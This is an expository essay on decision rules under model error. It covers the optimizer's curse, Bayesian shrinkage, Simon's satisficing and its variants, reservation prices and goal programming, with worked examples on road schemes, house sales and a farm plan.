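# Satisficing and target-based decision rules under model error

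## Why maximising an estimate leads to disappointment

Under a satisficing or target-based decision rule, a decision maker sets a level of performance that counts as good enough and looks for an option that reaches it, rather than the option with the highest score. Such rules belong to decision theory and operations research. Formal versions include goal programming, which minimises how far a plan falls from its stated goals, and robust satisficing, which picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the model and still reach the required level. One reason to consider these rules is that the model behind the scores is always wrong somewhere, and a search for the highest score tends to select an option whose score is too high.

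The *true objective* is what the decision maker cares about, and nobody can measure or compute it exactly. The *proxy* is the quantity used to score the options instead, such as a profit forecast, a benefit-cost ratio or an average from an experiment. *Model error* is any gap between the two. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, describe the gap in terms of budget. An option's true value is the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, perhaps at a cost of millions, while the available estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job.

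Suppose a road agency ranks possible schemes by predicted benefit. Some of its model's error is random noise. For example, the traffic counts fell in an unusual week, and a second count would come out differently. Some comes from the coefficients and probabilities. If the model overvalues an hour of travel time or underestimates the probability of a flood, it does so for every scheme. Some also comes from features the model omits, such as the peace of a village that the new road would cut in two. Repeating the traffic counts would average out the noise but would not correct the other two kinds of error.

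*Exploitation of model error* means choosing an option because its score is too high. Picking the top-scoring option is enough to cause this, even when nobody intends it and the scores' only flaw is noise.

### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is the expected overestimate of the option with the highest estimated value. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that each option's estimates would average to its true value if analysts repeated the study many times. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a three-line proof, following Smith and Winkler, in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In the proof, t is an option's true value, v is its estimate, c is the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b is the option that is truly best.

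1. v(c) − t(c) ≥ v(c) − t(b), because no true value is higher than t(b).
2. v(c) − t(b) ≥ v(b) − t(b), because no estimate is higher than v(c).
3. v(b) − t(b) averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased, so v(c) − t(c) averages zero or more.

The true values determine which option is b before anyone makes an estimate, so an unbiased estimate of b is correct on average. Which option is c depends partly on noise in the estimates, so the estimate of c can be too high on average even when every option's estimate is unbiased. The argument doesn't require the errors to be bell-shaped or independent, or the estimates to be equally accurate. The average overestimate is strictly positive whenever noise has some chance of lifting another option's estimate above that of the best one.

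Smith and Winkler calculate the expected disappointment when all options are equally good and their estimates carry independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one. In the pages that Ben-Haim reprints, it is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These figures scale with the noise, so a firm whose profit forecasts have a standard error of £10 million, and which picks the best-looking of ten equally good projects, should expect to fall short of its forecast by about £15 million. The disappointment grows more slowly as the list lengthens. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives a figure of 1.74 for fifteen options.

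Options are seldom equally good, and the original paper's simulation of unequal options contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart, again with unit noise. The corrected disappointment is much larger than first reported and falls more slowly as the gap widens.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
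|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment is greatest in the top row, where the options are identical. A decision maker there loses nothing by taking the option with the highest estimate, since every other option would have turned out the same. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) makes this point about the word "curse", arguing that the optimiser need not be making bad decisions and that the error is in the forecast of what those decisions will bring.

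In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this as an identity for experiments in which a firm tries several treatments and deploys the one with the best observed average. The overestimate of the chosen treatment relative to its own true mean equals its overestimate relative to the best treatment's true mean, plus the regret, which is the true value lost by deploying the wrong treatment. In the table's middle row, where the gap is 1.0, the chance of a wrong choice is 0.27 and a wrong choice loses either one unit or two. Average regret is therefore at least 0.27, and expected disappointment is 0.54. In the top row, regret is zero and disappointment is 0.85.

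So a correction that makes forecasts more accurate may not improve the choice, and the reverse is also true. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best on every measure. The raw estimate kept regret lowest because it uses all the data to identify the best treatment. For forecasting the winner's value, cross-fitting (picking the winner on one part of the data and valuing it on another) worked best when the treatments were similar, and the raw estimate worked best when they were far apart.

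Many small choices can add up to the same effect. In the 2026 blog post's decision tree, an analyst first learns which of many situations has arisen and then picks one of two actions. If the analyst values the whole tree by averaging the higher of the two estimates in each situation, the errors do not cancel, because they all tend to be overestimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimistic bias for decisions tuned to minimise a loss computed from a sample, rather than picked from a list. It links this bias to overfitting, the tendency of a statistical model to fit chance features of its data.

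### Errors that options share

The figures above assume that the options' errors are independent. In practice, the estimates often share inputs. In one of Smith and Winkler's cases, competing plans for developing an oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground.

Their illustration has two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount, say 10. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an option overestimated by 10. The other 25% of the time, both estimates are too low, and the chosen option is underestimated by 10. The average overestimate is therefore 5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, one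 estimate is always too high, so the overestimate is always 10.

Positive correlation between errors shrinks the curse because an error that raises every score equally gives no option an advantage over another. The forecast may still be badly wrong on any one occasion, but it has no tendency to be too high.

### Errors that more data will not remove

Wrong coefficients are also a kind of shared error, but they favour options with more of the overweighted feature rather than raising every score equally. Suppose the road agency's model gives 1.5 points for each unit of travel time saved and 1 point for each unit of accidents avoided, when both weights should be 1. Scheme A saves 40 units of time and avoids 10 of accidents, while Scheme B saves 20 and avoids 35. The model scores A at 70 and B at 65, but their true values are 50 and 55. The maximiser picks A, overestimating its value by 20 points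 and getting 5 points less than B would have given. The example contains no noise, so counting the traffic again would not change the choice.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that management research has largely overlooked errors of this sort. They examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains from a data-driven policy, and all but two measured the gain using a predictive model's predictions of what would have happened under different decisions. Authors who defended the practice often pointed out that the model was accurate on fresh data, or that they had fitted one model to choose the policy and a second, on separate data, to evaluate it. Splitting the data this way removes the winner's curse when noise is the only problem, but it fails when both models are wrong in the same places.

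To see how much this could matter, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, a problem on which earlier studies had reported employment gains of 22–75%. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method estimated gains of around 60%. The gains in the earlier studies may still be real, and one of those teams has since produced estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. But the standard method would have produced large estimates either way, so it cannot show whether the gains are real.

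### The maximiser's own remedy

Someone who wants to go on maximising has a good reply to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as the noisy readings they are and mixing each one with a prior, a statement of what options of this kind are usually worth before anyone studies them. Suppose that true values in the relevant class follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that an unbiased estimate v carries normal noise with standard deviation τ. Then the best guess at the option's true value, its posterior mean, is

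m + w(v − m), where w = s² / (s² + τ²).

The weight w lies between zero and one. The noisier the estimate, the more the formula pulls it towards m, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. The decision maker then picks the option with the highest shrunken value.

If every option has the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage moves every estimate toward the prior mean by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice. If the noise differs between options, shrinkage can change their order. For example, suppose a class of projects has a mean true value of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.

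| Project | Estimate | Noise (τ) | Weight (w) | Shrunken value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0.31 | 72.3 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 84.0 |

A leads B by 10 points on the raw estimates. After shrinkage, B leads by nearly 12, because most of A's raw lead is the kind a noisy study produces by chance.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. An option's posterior mean is its average true value given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so learning that an option ranked first does not change its expected value. This holds for distributions of any shape, provided that the assumed distributions are correct.

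That proviso is hard to meet. Ben-Haim, who favours a target-based alternative, accepts the result but asks where the distributions would come from. The example above allows for some error. With everything else unchanged, B stays ahead as long as the analyst puts A's noise above about 16, or the mean of the class below about 84. But an analyst who believes that A's estimate is as reliable as B's will give A a shrunken value of 92, choose it, and receive 72.3 on average. That is a disappointment of almost 20 points, even though the analyst believes the estimate has been corrected.

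A cruder correction, subtracting the average bias from each estimate, can lead to worse choices. In an example from Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, ten options have widely spread true values and estimates that are accurate apart from being 2 too high. Another ten have true values with little spread, and their estimates have almost no average bias but are extremely noisy. The highest estimate tends to come from the noisy group, although the best option is usually in the other. Subtracting the average bias lowers the reliable estimates and barely changes the noisy ones, which reduces the true value of the chosen option by about 0.4 on average.

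Analysts with a long record of similar decisions can estimate the prior from that record. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for online experiments that also gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. But the formula corrects only for the errors included in it. In the road example, it would pull the scores of A and B towards the same mean and leave A in front, because nothing in the formula represents an overpriced hour. Shrinking by the wrong amount is also a model error. In one of Bastani and colleagues' constructions, the false gains arise because the policy exploits a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting.

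### Optimism or selection?

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large infrastructure projects, has argued in a series of papers that project promoters misrepresent their figures, because honest errors would average around zero and cost overruns do not. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that honest errors average around zero only across all proposed projects. Among the projects an agency selected because they looked cheap or beneficial, even unbiased forecasts will show overruns on average. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, but argue that an average overrun does not prove it.

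Forecasts can still be useful for choosing projects despite this bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden's national planning process and treated their stated costs and benefits as the truth. They then added random errors and picked the 100 proposals with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects fell short of their forecasts, but their true ratios were on average far better than those of a random selection, even when the errors were large.

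*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, however, reports from what it calls the largest dataset of its kind that estimates for public investments are themselves inaccurate and biased, with overwhelming statistical significance. But overruns can be observed only on projects that were built, and it is hard to separate biased estimates from the effect of choosing the highest ones using data on chosen options alone. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö demonstrate this with simulated decisions in which built-in over-optimism caused 44% of the disappointment. A standard regression on the chosen options attributed 100% of the disappointment to over-optimism, while their own method, which also uses the estimates of the rejected options, attributed about 49%.

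They then applied the method to 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. Because 131 of the contracts had a single bidder, and so involved no selection among bids, they used the average gap between bid and final payment on those contracts to measure systematic error. In the model, systematic error accounts for about 24% of the overrun and selection for 67%, with 9% unexplained. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0–45% for systematic error and 49–82% for selection, and the calculation assumes that systematic error works the same way on contracts with one bidder as on contracts with many. If contractors bid lower when they face rivals and recover the money through later changes to the contract, the selection share could include some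 deliberate underbidding, though it would take a lot of it to make selection a minor factor.

The same case partly answers Ben-Haim's question. Shrinking the bids with the fitted model would have cut the overrun to $0.25 billion, but this was possible only in hindsight, because fitting the model required the final costs. But the department's engineers had estimated the cost of each project beforehand. If their estimates had been used as the prior means, the overrun would have been $0.63 billion.

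With a prior of that quality, the case for a target looks weak. If the prior and the noise levels are right, no rule that uses the same estimates has a higher expected true value than shrinking them and taking the best. A target can do better only when the prior or noise levels are wrong, or when the error lies in a coefficient or an omitted feature that shrinkage does not correct. Even then, a target does not necessarily help. Options that clear a threshold are also overestimated on average, and Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a higher threshold increases this bias. But a target may still help when a proxy keeps rising after the true objective has begun to fall, because the highest-scoring option is then a poor choice.

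## What satisficing means

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed choosing an option that meets a target as a simpler alternative to maximising. To maximise, as the standard theory of choice requires, a person must know the possible outcomes of every option, rank them all and often attach a probability to each. Simon argued that this is too much to expect of people, and he saw no evidence that anyone does it in a choice of any complexity. He first called the simpler procedure satisficing in a second paper in 1956, which showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could use it to stay alive. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs review more than 60 years of research on it in *Satisficing* (2022).

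In Simon's procedure, the decision maker sets an aspiration level (the target), examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. If none does, they lower the level. Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any price at or above $15,000 has a payoff of 1, and lower prices have a payoff of 0.

Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both have a payoff of 1, although $25,000 is obviously better. Simon defended this by arguing that offers may arrive in sequence, so that the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. He added that extra money may matter less and less to the seller, in which case a two-valued payoff is a fair approximation. Neither argument depends on the seller having a faulty model.

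Simon also allowed several targets at once. Someone comparing jobs can set separate minimum levels for salary, climate and prestige, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

### Four rules with one name

Writers have since used "satisficing" for at least four different rules. Suppose a seller has a target of £300,000 and receives the five offers below, in this order. Buyers sometimes withdraw or reduce their offers after a survey, so the last column gives the seller's estimated probability of actually receiving £300,000 or more.

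| Buyer | Offer | Weeks to complete | Chance of receiving at least £300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £290,000 | 4 | 0% |
| B | £305,000 | 20 | 70% |
| C | £340,000 | 16 | 60% |
| D | £310,000 | 6 | 80% |
| E | £302,000 | 10 | 95% |

A seller who maximises the offered price takes C, while one who stops at the first acceptable offer takes B and never hears from C, D or E. The second seller's choice depends on the order of arrival. If the buyers had come in reverse, that seller would have taken E.

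If a seller has all five offers at once, they may accept any that meets the target. Here that means B, C, D or E, and the rule does not determine which. Simon acknowledged that his basic procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one.

A seller can also treat the target as a constraint while maximising or minimising something else. A seller who wants to move quickly takes D, the fastest sale among the offers that reach £300,000. Simon compared a target to a constraint in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of linear limits. Requiring a minimum payoff adds one more limit, and any plan within the limits is acceptable. But a seller who looks for the fastest acceptable sale is optimising again, and the optimizer's curse now applies to the completion times. D's six weeks is the shortest estimate among the acceptable offers,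 so it is likely to be too short.

Finally, a seller can maximise the probability of reaching the target, and so choose E. Maximising the expected value of Simon's payoffs leads to the same choice, because that expected value equals the probability of success. For E, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Artinger and colleagues trace an early version of this rule to Karl Borch, who in 1968 modelled a decision maker trying to minimise the probability of bankruptcy. Here too the seller picks the option with the highest score, so they may choose one whose probability of success they have overestimated.

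In a draft of his paper, Simon (1953) listed further variants. The strictest, which he kept in 1955, requires every possible outcome of an option to reach the target. None of the five offers meets this requirement, and it guarantees a satisfactory result only if the decision maker has listed every outcome that could occur. Another variant requires only that the expected payoff reach the target. A third limits the probability of falling short, and a limit of 25% would admit D and E.

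### When search is costly

People have given three reasons for satisficing. The most familiar is that looking for more options takes time and money. This reason leads to a target that maximises the expected payoff after accounting for the time and money spent searching.

Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount between £250,000 and £350,000, and each week on the market costs the seller £2,000. There is no deadline, and these conditions don't change. Let r be the amount, after future costs, that the seller can expect from refusing the current offer and continuing optimally. The seller should accept any offer above r and refuse any offer below it, so r is the best target. Economists call it the *reservation price*.

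At that price, the cost of waiting another week, c, equals the expected gain from the next offer, x. In thousands of pounds, the chance that x exceeds r is (350 − r)/100, and the average excess when it does is (350 − r)/2. Multiplying the two gives

c = E[max(x − r, 0)] = (350 − r)² / 200.

With c = 2, (350 − r)² is 400 and r is 330. The table compares this target with others. All figures are in thousands of pounds except the weeks.

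| Target | Average accepted offer | Average weeks | Average waiting cost | Average net receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 330 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 325.0 |
| 320 | 335 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 328.3 |
| 330 | 340 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 330.0 |
| 340 | 345 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 325.0 |

With a target of £330,000, the seller in the earlier example would refuse offers A and B and accept C, which the price maximiser would also accept.

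Simon derived a similar result in an appendix, with a final date for the sale instead of a weekly cost. The best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect from holding out, so the calculation works backwards from the final date. Suppose there are three offers from the same range. A seller who refuses the first two must take the last, which is worth £300,000 on average, so the acceptance price for the second offer is £300,000. With that rule, the seller can expect an average of £312,500 from the last two offers, which is therefore the acceptance price for the first.

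The "secretary problem" has a similar solution. An employer sees candidates in random order, can rank them only against those already seen, and cannot call anyone back. To maximise the chance of hiring the best, the employer should reject about the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them.

In all these cases, the person who stops at a target is maximising, with the limits on search included in the calculation. The target also depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it. If offers actually ranged from £220,000 to £320,000, the seller with a target of £330,000 would keep paying £2,000 a week and never sell. The right target would have been £300,000. Simon pointed out that calculating the best price takes "virtually complete information as to the probability distribution of offers". He expected a seller without that information to start with a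 high target, watch the offers and adjust it.

### When nobody can compute the optimum

People also satisfice because finding the best option would take too much calculation. Simon examined two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move.

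A chess player knows the rules exactly, so the difficulty of choosing a move does not come from model error, and a powerful enough computer would remove it. The player also cannot always find the best moment to stop calculating by weighing the effort of further calculation against its benefit. As Artinger and colleagues note, working out how much to calculate itself takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into that.

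### When the decision maker cannot trust the model

Only the remaining reason, that the model may be wrong, concerns model error. Artinger and colleagues distinguish three situations. Under *risk*, the decision maker knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in the calculation that gave £330,000. Under *ambiguity*, the probabilities are unknown. Under *uncertainty*, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. For example, a house seller might not have considered that the council could announce a new road past the garden.

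Simon reported that he had informally observed how people respond to such doubts. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he gave them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

A bad model does not by itself justify any of the four rules. Stopping at the first acceptable offer avoids a search for the highest score but still relies on the accepted offer's score. Maximising the probability of reaching a target relies on a whole set of estimated probabilities.

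### Is it ever rational to refuse something better?

Philosophers distinguish *instrumental* satisficing, where settling for less in one choice serves a better result overall, from *genuine* satisficing, where a person would settle for less even if doing so saved nothing. Almost everyone accepts the instrumental kind. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper, argues against the genuine kind using the example of Moe, who has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. No time passes between the offers, all of them remain open, and Moe knows every figure in advance and cares only about price. Taking the fourth offer would get him less money and save him nothing, so it is hard to see how it could be rational.

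The case against him runs as follows.

1. Moe prefers the fourth offer to the third because it is higher.
2. The fifth offer is higher still, and nothing counts against it.
3. If a higher price is a reason to prefer the fourth offer to the third, it is also a reason to prefer the fifth to the fourth.
4. Moe therefore has no justification for taking the fourth.

Michael Slote, a leading defender of genuine satisficing, denies that a rational choice needs a justification of this kind. He holds that whether a choice is reasonable depends on the chooser's beliefs, so someone who thinks moderation is a virtue can reasonably be content with modest wealth. *We Are Optimizers* replies that if a choice is rational whenever the chooser finds it reasonable, calling it rational gives no guidance.

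Other defenders challenge the second premise by finding something in favour of the lesser option. Patricia Greenspan describes being on holiday on the Italian Riviera and declining a trip to Rome, where she would have been happier, because she was content where she was. *We Are Optimizers* replies with invented numbers. Suppose seven days remain, and a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome 12. If the journey takes one day and its hassle subtracts 2 units, Rome offers 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying. With these numbers, the example does not show anyone rationally choosing less. If she values contentment for its own sake, that value should also be counted in the comparison.

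Another defence of satisficing, which *We Are Optimizers* attributes to Michael Byron among others, is that sometimes no option is best. An engineer choosing a road surface may have to weigh drainage, ease of paving and durability, which have no common measure. *We Are Optimizers* replies that the engineer can still assign weights for this particular road. In its illustration, weights of 0.2 for drainage, 0.1 for ease and 0.7 for durability give scores of 0.70 for concrete, 0.66 for hot-rolled asphalt and 0.59 for porous asphalt.

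David Schmidtz argues that optimising can never begin, because the chooser would first have to find the best point to stop deliberating, then the best way to find that point, and so on. *We Are Optimizers* answers that satisficers face the same regress. It proposes that people settle for a good-enough set of options and then pick the best option in it. This concedes much of Simon's position, since his seller also stops before examining everything.

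In Moe's case, the argument against satisficing is hard to resist. Most attempts to defend his choice rely on something the example rules out, such as friendship with a buyer or a taste for moderation. Slote defends the choice without doing this, but he gives up the idea that a rational choice needs a reason other people could recognise.

But the example also rules out model error, because Moe knows every figure. Under model error, the second premise fails because the option with the higher score is not *known* to be better. If the engineer has swapped the weights for drainage and durability, the correct scores are 0.69 for porous asphalt, 0.66 for hot-rolled asphalt and 0.60 for concrete, which moves concrete from best to worst. An engineer who needed a score of 0.65 and was unsure which weights were right could choose hot-rolled asphalt without rejecting anything known to be better.

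An optimiser can reply that the engineer should put a probability on each set of weights and maximise the average score. If the two sets are equally likely, hot-rolled asphalt is again the best choice, averaging 0.66 against 0.65 for concrete and 0.64 for porous asphalt. But the engineer can do this only for errors they have thought of, the same limit that applied to shrinkage.

### When simple rules predict better

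Artinger and colleagues conclude that optimising is better than satisficing under risk, but that satisficing can do better than more complex methods under uncertainty or when nobody can compute the optimum. They explain many of its successes with a standard result about prediction:

average squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, averaging over the samples an analyst might have used to fit it. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. A method that estimates many coefficients can have low bias but high variance when data are scarce.

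For example, suppose a complex method has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, while a simple one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the simple method has the lower expected squared error, at 6 versus 10. If four times as much data cuts both variances to a quarter, the complex method has the lower error, at 3.25 versus 4.5.

Several of the studies they review found that simpler rules predicted better. Marketing managers often use the "hiatus" rule, which predicts that a customer will buy again only if the last purchase was within a set number of days. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a statistical model predicted better, but in data from three industries the hiatus rule matched or beat the model. In a later comparison on 60 datasets, the hiatus rule was the best single method, ahead of logistic regression and random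 forests, a machine-learning method. Another rule, "take-the-best", compares two options on the most reliable attribute that separates them and ignores the rest. Across 20 datasets, it fit the original data less accurately than multiple regression but predicted new data more accurately.

Ignoring information does little harm when one attribute dominates. If a linear model has weights of 4, 2 and 1 on three yes-or-no attributes, the first always determines the prediction, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Such conditions seem to be common. In half of the 51 datasets Özgür Şimşek examined, linear models led to the same choice as a rule based on the first distinguishing attribute in 90% of comparisons. But a study of 63 datasets by Şimşek and Buckmann found that the advantage of simple rules disappears with larger samples.

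These results support simple prediction more than settling for a good-enough option. The rules count as satisficing because they use a threshold to classify a case or to stop looking for information. Someone who uses take-the-best to look for the highest-valued house on a list is still trying to maximise. The benefit comes from avoiding noise in estimated coefficients. A rule that looks at a single attribute offers no general protection against omitted features, because it omits even more than a regression does.

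### Used-car dealers

Research on used-car pricing comes closer to Simon's own example. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, found that 97% of 628 dealers set prices by an aspiration level. The dealer chooses a starting price, keeps it for a fixed period and then lowers it if the car has not sold. The first customer willing to pay the current price gets the car. According to the study's working-paper version, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, they tracked two types of car for 15 months on Europe's largest online used-car platform, grouped cars whose advertised features were identical apart from price, and separately interviewed 55 dealers.

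Dealers commonly started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% after 24 days. This explains what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". One of them had seen two nearly identical BMWs at the same dealership, one more than 10% cheaper than the other. Suppose a car starts at €20,000 and its price falls by 3% every 24 days. After 96 days and four cuts, it costs about €17,700. If an identical car arrives that day and starts at €20,000, the older car is 11% cheaper, although the dealer has no reason to think it is worse.

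Dealers adjusted the starting price, the waiting period and the size of the price cut to local conditions, including the number of competitors and population density. Dealers with more buyers and rivals nearby can tell sooner that a price is too high, and they waited less time before cutting it. A standard economic model, in which each seller plays an equilibrium strategy, fits the overall spread of prices but does not predict how individual dealers change theirs over time.

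The study is good evidence that people use Simon's procedure where demand is hard to estimate. It is weaker evidence that the procedure is profitable. Artinger and Gigerenzer report only "first evidence" that it can earn more than the equilibrium strategy. Even if it does, a dealer might earn still more by estimating demand and choosing the price with the highest expected profit.

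## Goal programming and deviation-minimising solutions

Simon's job-seeker set separate minimum levels for salary, climate and prestige. People who plan factories, budgets or farms often have several targets too, and may find that no plan meets them all. With *goal programming*, they measure how far each plan would miss each target and look for a plan that keeps those misses small.

### From regression to targets

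The method began as a way of fitting a formula to data. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, trace it to a 1955 paper in which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson designed a pay formula for executives in a division of General Electric. The formula had to obey conditions set in advance, including the signs of some coefficients, and ordinary regression could not impose them. Minimising the squared errors under such conditions was too hard to compute in the mid-1950s. They minimised the sum of the absolute errors instead, which they could write as a linear programme by splitting each error into two parts:

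f(x) + n − p = t, with n ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0.

In the regression, t is an observed figure and f(x) is the figure the formula gives. The *deviation variables* are the shortfall n, the amount by which f(x) is below t, and the excess p, the amount by which it is above t. Minimising n + p makes at least one of them zero, so their sum equals the size of the error.

In 1961 Charnes and Cooper applied the same device, which they now called goal programming, to linear programmes with no solution. They kept some of the conflicting requirements as strict limits and turned the rest into goals to approach as closely as possible. In the early 1960s the engineer James Ignizio used the method to place antennas for the Saturn/Apollo moon mission. Modern writers base goal programming on Simon's satisficing, with t as the target.

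In the pay study, a deviation was the formula's error, but in planning it is the distance between a model's prediction, f(x), and a target, t. This distance doesn't measure whether the prediction is right, so a plan with zero deviation can still miss every target in practice.

### What the penalties assume

The planner decides which deviations are unwanted, such as a shortfall in profit, an excess of pollution, or possibly both for a quantity that should be exact, such as the calcium in a diet. A planner who penalises only one side assumes that going past the target brings neither gain nor loss, while one who penalises both assumes that overshooting does harm. The standard forms also rest on the assumption that each further unit of deviation is equally bad, however far the plan is from the target. González-Pachón and Romero call these assumptions very strong. In one variant, the planner gives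 a range instead of a single target, and any result within the range carries no penalty.

Charnes and Cooper's own example shows that the choice between two-sided and one-sided penalties matters. Two quantities, a and b, must satisfy 3a + 2b ≤ 12 and 5a ≤ 10, and the planner has two goals, that a + b be at least 8 and that b − a be at least 4. No pair of values satisfies both constraints and both goals. With two-sided penalties on the goals, the best solution is a = 0.8 and b = 4.8, which falls short of the first goal by 2.4 and meets the second exactly. With penalties on shortfalls only, it is a = 0 and b = 6, which falls short of the first goal by 2 and exceeds the second by 2. González-Pachón and Romero present the one-sided version as a rewriting of the two-sided one, but the solutions differ. The one-sided version fits this example better because both goals are minimums.

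### A farm with one goal

A farmer has 100 acres and a model that predicts a profit of £300 per acre for crop x and £200 for crop y. Let x and y also stand for the acres of each. Maximising predicted profit puts all the land under x, for £30,000. Suppose the farmer would be content with £24,000:

300x + 200y + n − p = 24,000, with x + y ≤ 100.

Many plans have zero deviation. One is (40, 60), meaning 40 acres of x and 60 of y. Others are (80, 0), which leaves 20 acres idle, and every plan on the straight line between the two. A one-sided penalty, which counts only shortfalls, enlarges the acceptable set to include the maximiser's plan, because £30,000 is above the target. A two-sided penalty would exclude that plan, but only by treating an extra £6,000 as a failure.

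Now suppose that crop x really earns £180 per acre.

| Plan | Predicted profit | True profit | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0), the maximiser's | £30,000 | £18,000 | £12,000 |
| (40, 60) | £24,000 | £19,200 | £4,800 |
| (80, 0) | £24,000 | £14,400 | £9,600 |

Both target-meeting plans fall short of their forecasts by less than the maximiser's plan does, but one earns £1,200 more than the maximiser's plan and the other earns £3,600 less. Along the line between them, true profit is 24,000 − 120x, which exceeds the maximiser's £18,000 only if the farmer plants fewer than 50 acres of x. This holds for a quarter of the line, so whether the farmer does better than the maximiser depends on which target-meeting plan the farmer chooses.

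### Adding a second goal

Suppose an acre of crop x causes 3 units of pollution and an acre of crop y causes 1, and the farmer wants no more than 180 units in total. The new goal is 3x + y + n − p = 180, and here the excess p is unwanted.

Only (40, 60) now meets both goals. If the farmer uses all the land, predicted profit is 20,000 + 100x and pollution is 100 + 2x, so the profit goal requires at least 40 acres of x and the pollution goal allows at most 40. Leaving land idle does not help, because the farmer would then need more than 40 acres of x to reach £24,000.

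If crop x actually earns £180, this plan brings in £19,200, against £18,000 for planting x alone. But a farmer who maximised profit under the same pollution limit would also choose (40, 60). The protection therefore came from the pollution goal, which limited the crop whose profit the model overestimated, and not from settling for £24,000.

A second goal can just as easily limit the wrong crop. If the model is right about x but crop y really earns £100, (40, 60) earns £18,000, while planting only x earns the full £30,000.

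Whether that is a loss depends on why the farmer set the limit. With true profits of £300 and £100, every plan earns exactly £100 per unit of pollution, so no plan within the limit can earn more than £18,000. Planting only x would earn £30,000 but cause 300 units of pollution. A farmer who cares about pollution has therefore lost nothing through the error, while one who added the limit only as a hedge against a bad profit forecast has given up £12,000.

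The pollution figures could also be wrong. If crop x causes 4 units per acre, the plan (40, 60) produces 220 units. The plan only just meets each goal, so any unfavourable error in a coefficient makes it miss one.

### When no plan meets every goal

If the farmer lowers the pollution limit to 150, the two goals conflict. Goal programming has three standard ways to choose a compromise.

- The *weighted* form minimises the sum of the unwanted deviations, after multiplying each by a weight and dividing it by a scaling factor, often the target itself.
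- The *lexicographic* form ranks the goals. It minimises the deviation from the first, then uses the second only to choose among plans that tie on the first, and so on.
- The *minimax* form minimises the largest weighted deviation.

The table shows the results of applying them to the farm, with each deviation measured as a percentage of its target and the goals weighted equally where weights apply. The last two columns show true profit under each error considered above.

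| Form | Plan | Predicted profit | Pollution | True profit if x earns £180 | True profit if y earns £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | (25, 75) | £22,500 | 150 | £19,500 | £15,000 |
| Minimax | (28.6, 71.4) | £22,857 | 157 | £19,429 | £15,714 |
| Lexicographic, profit first | (40, 60) | £24,000 | 180 | £19,200 | £18,000 |

The weighted plan meets the pollution goal and misses the profit goal by 6.25%, while the minimax plan misses each goal by about 4.8%. Ranking pollution first gives the same plan as the weighted form. An *extended* version mixes the weighted and minimax formulas, for people who find both extremes unacceptable.

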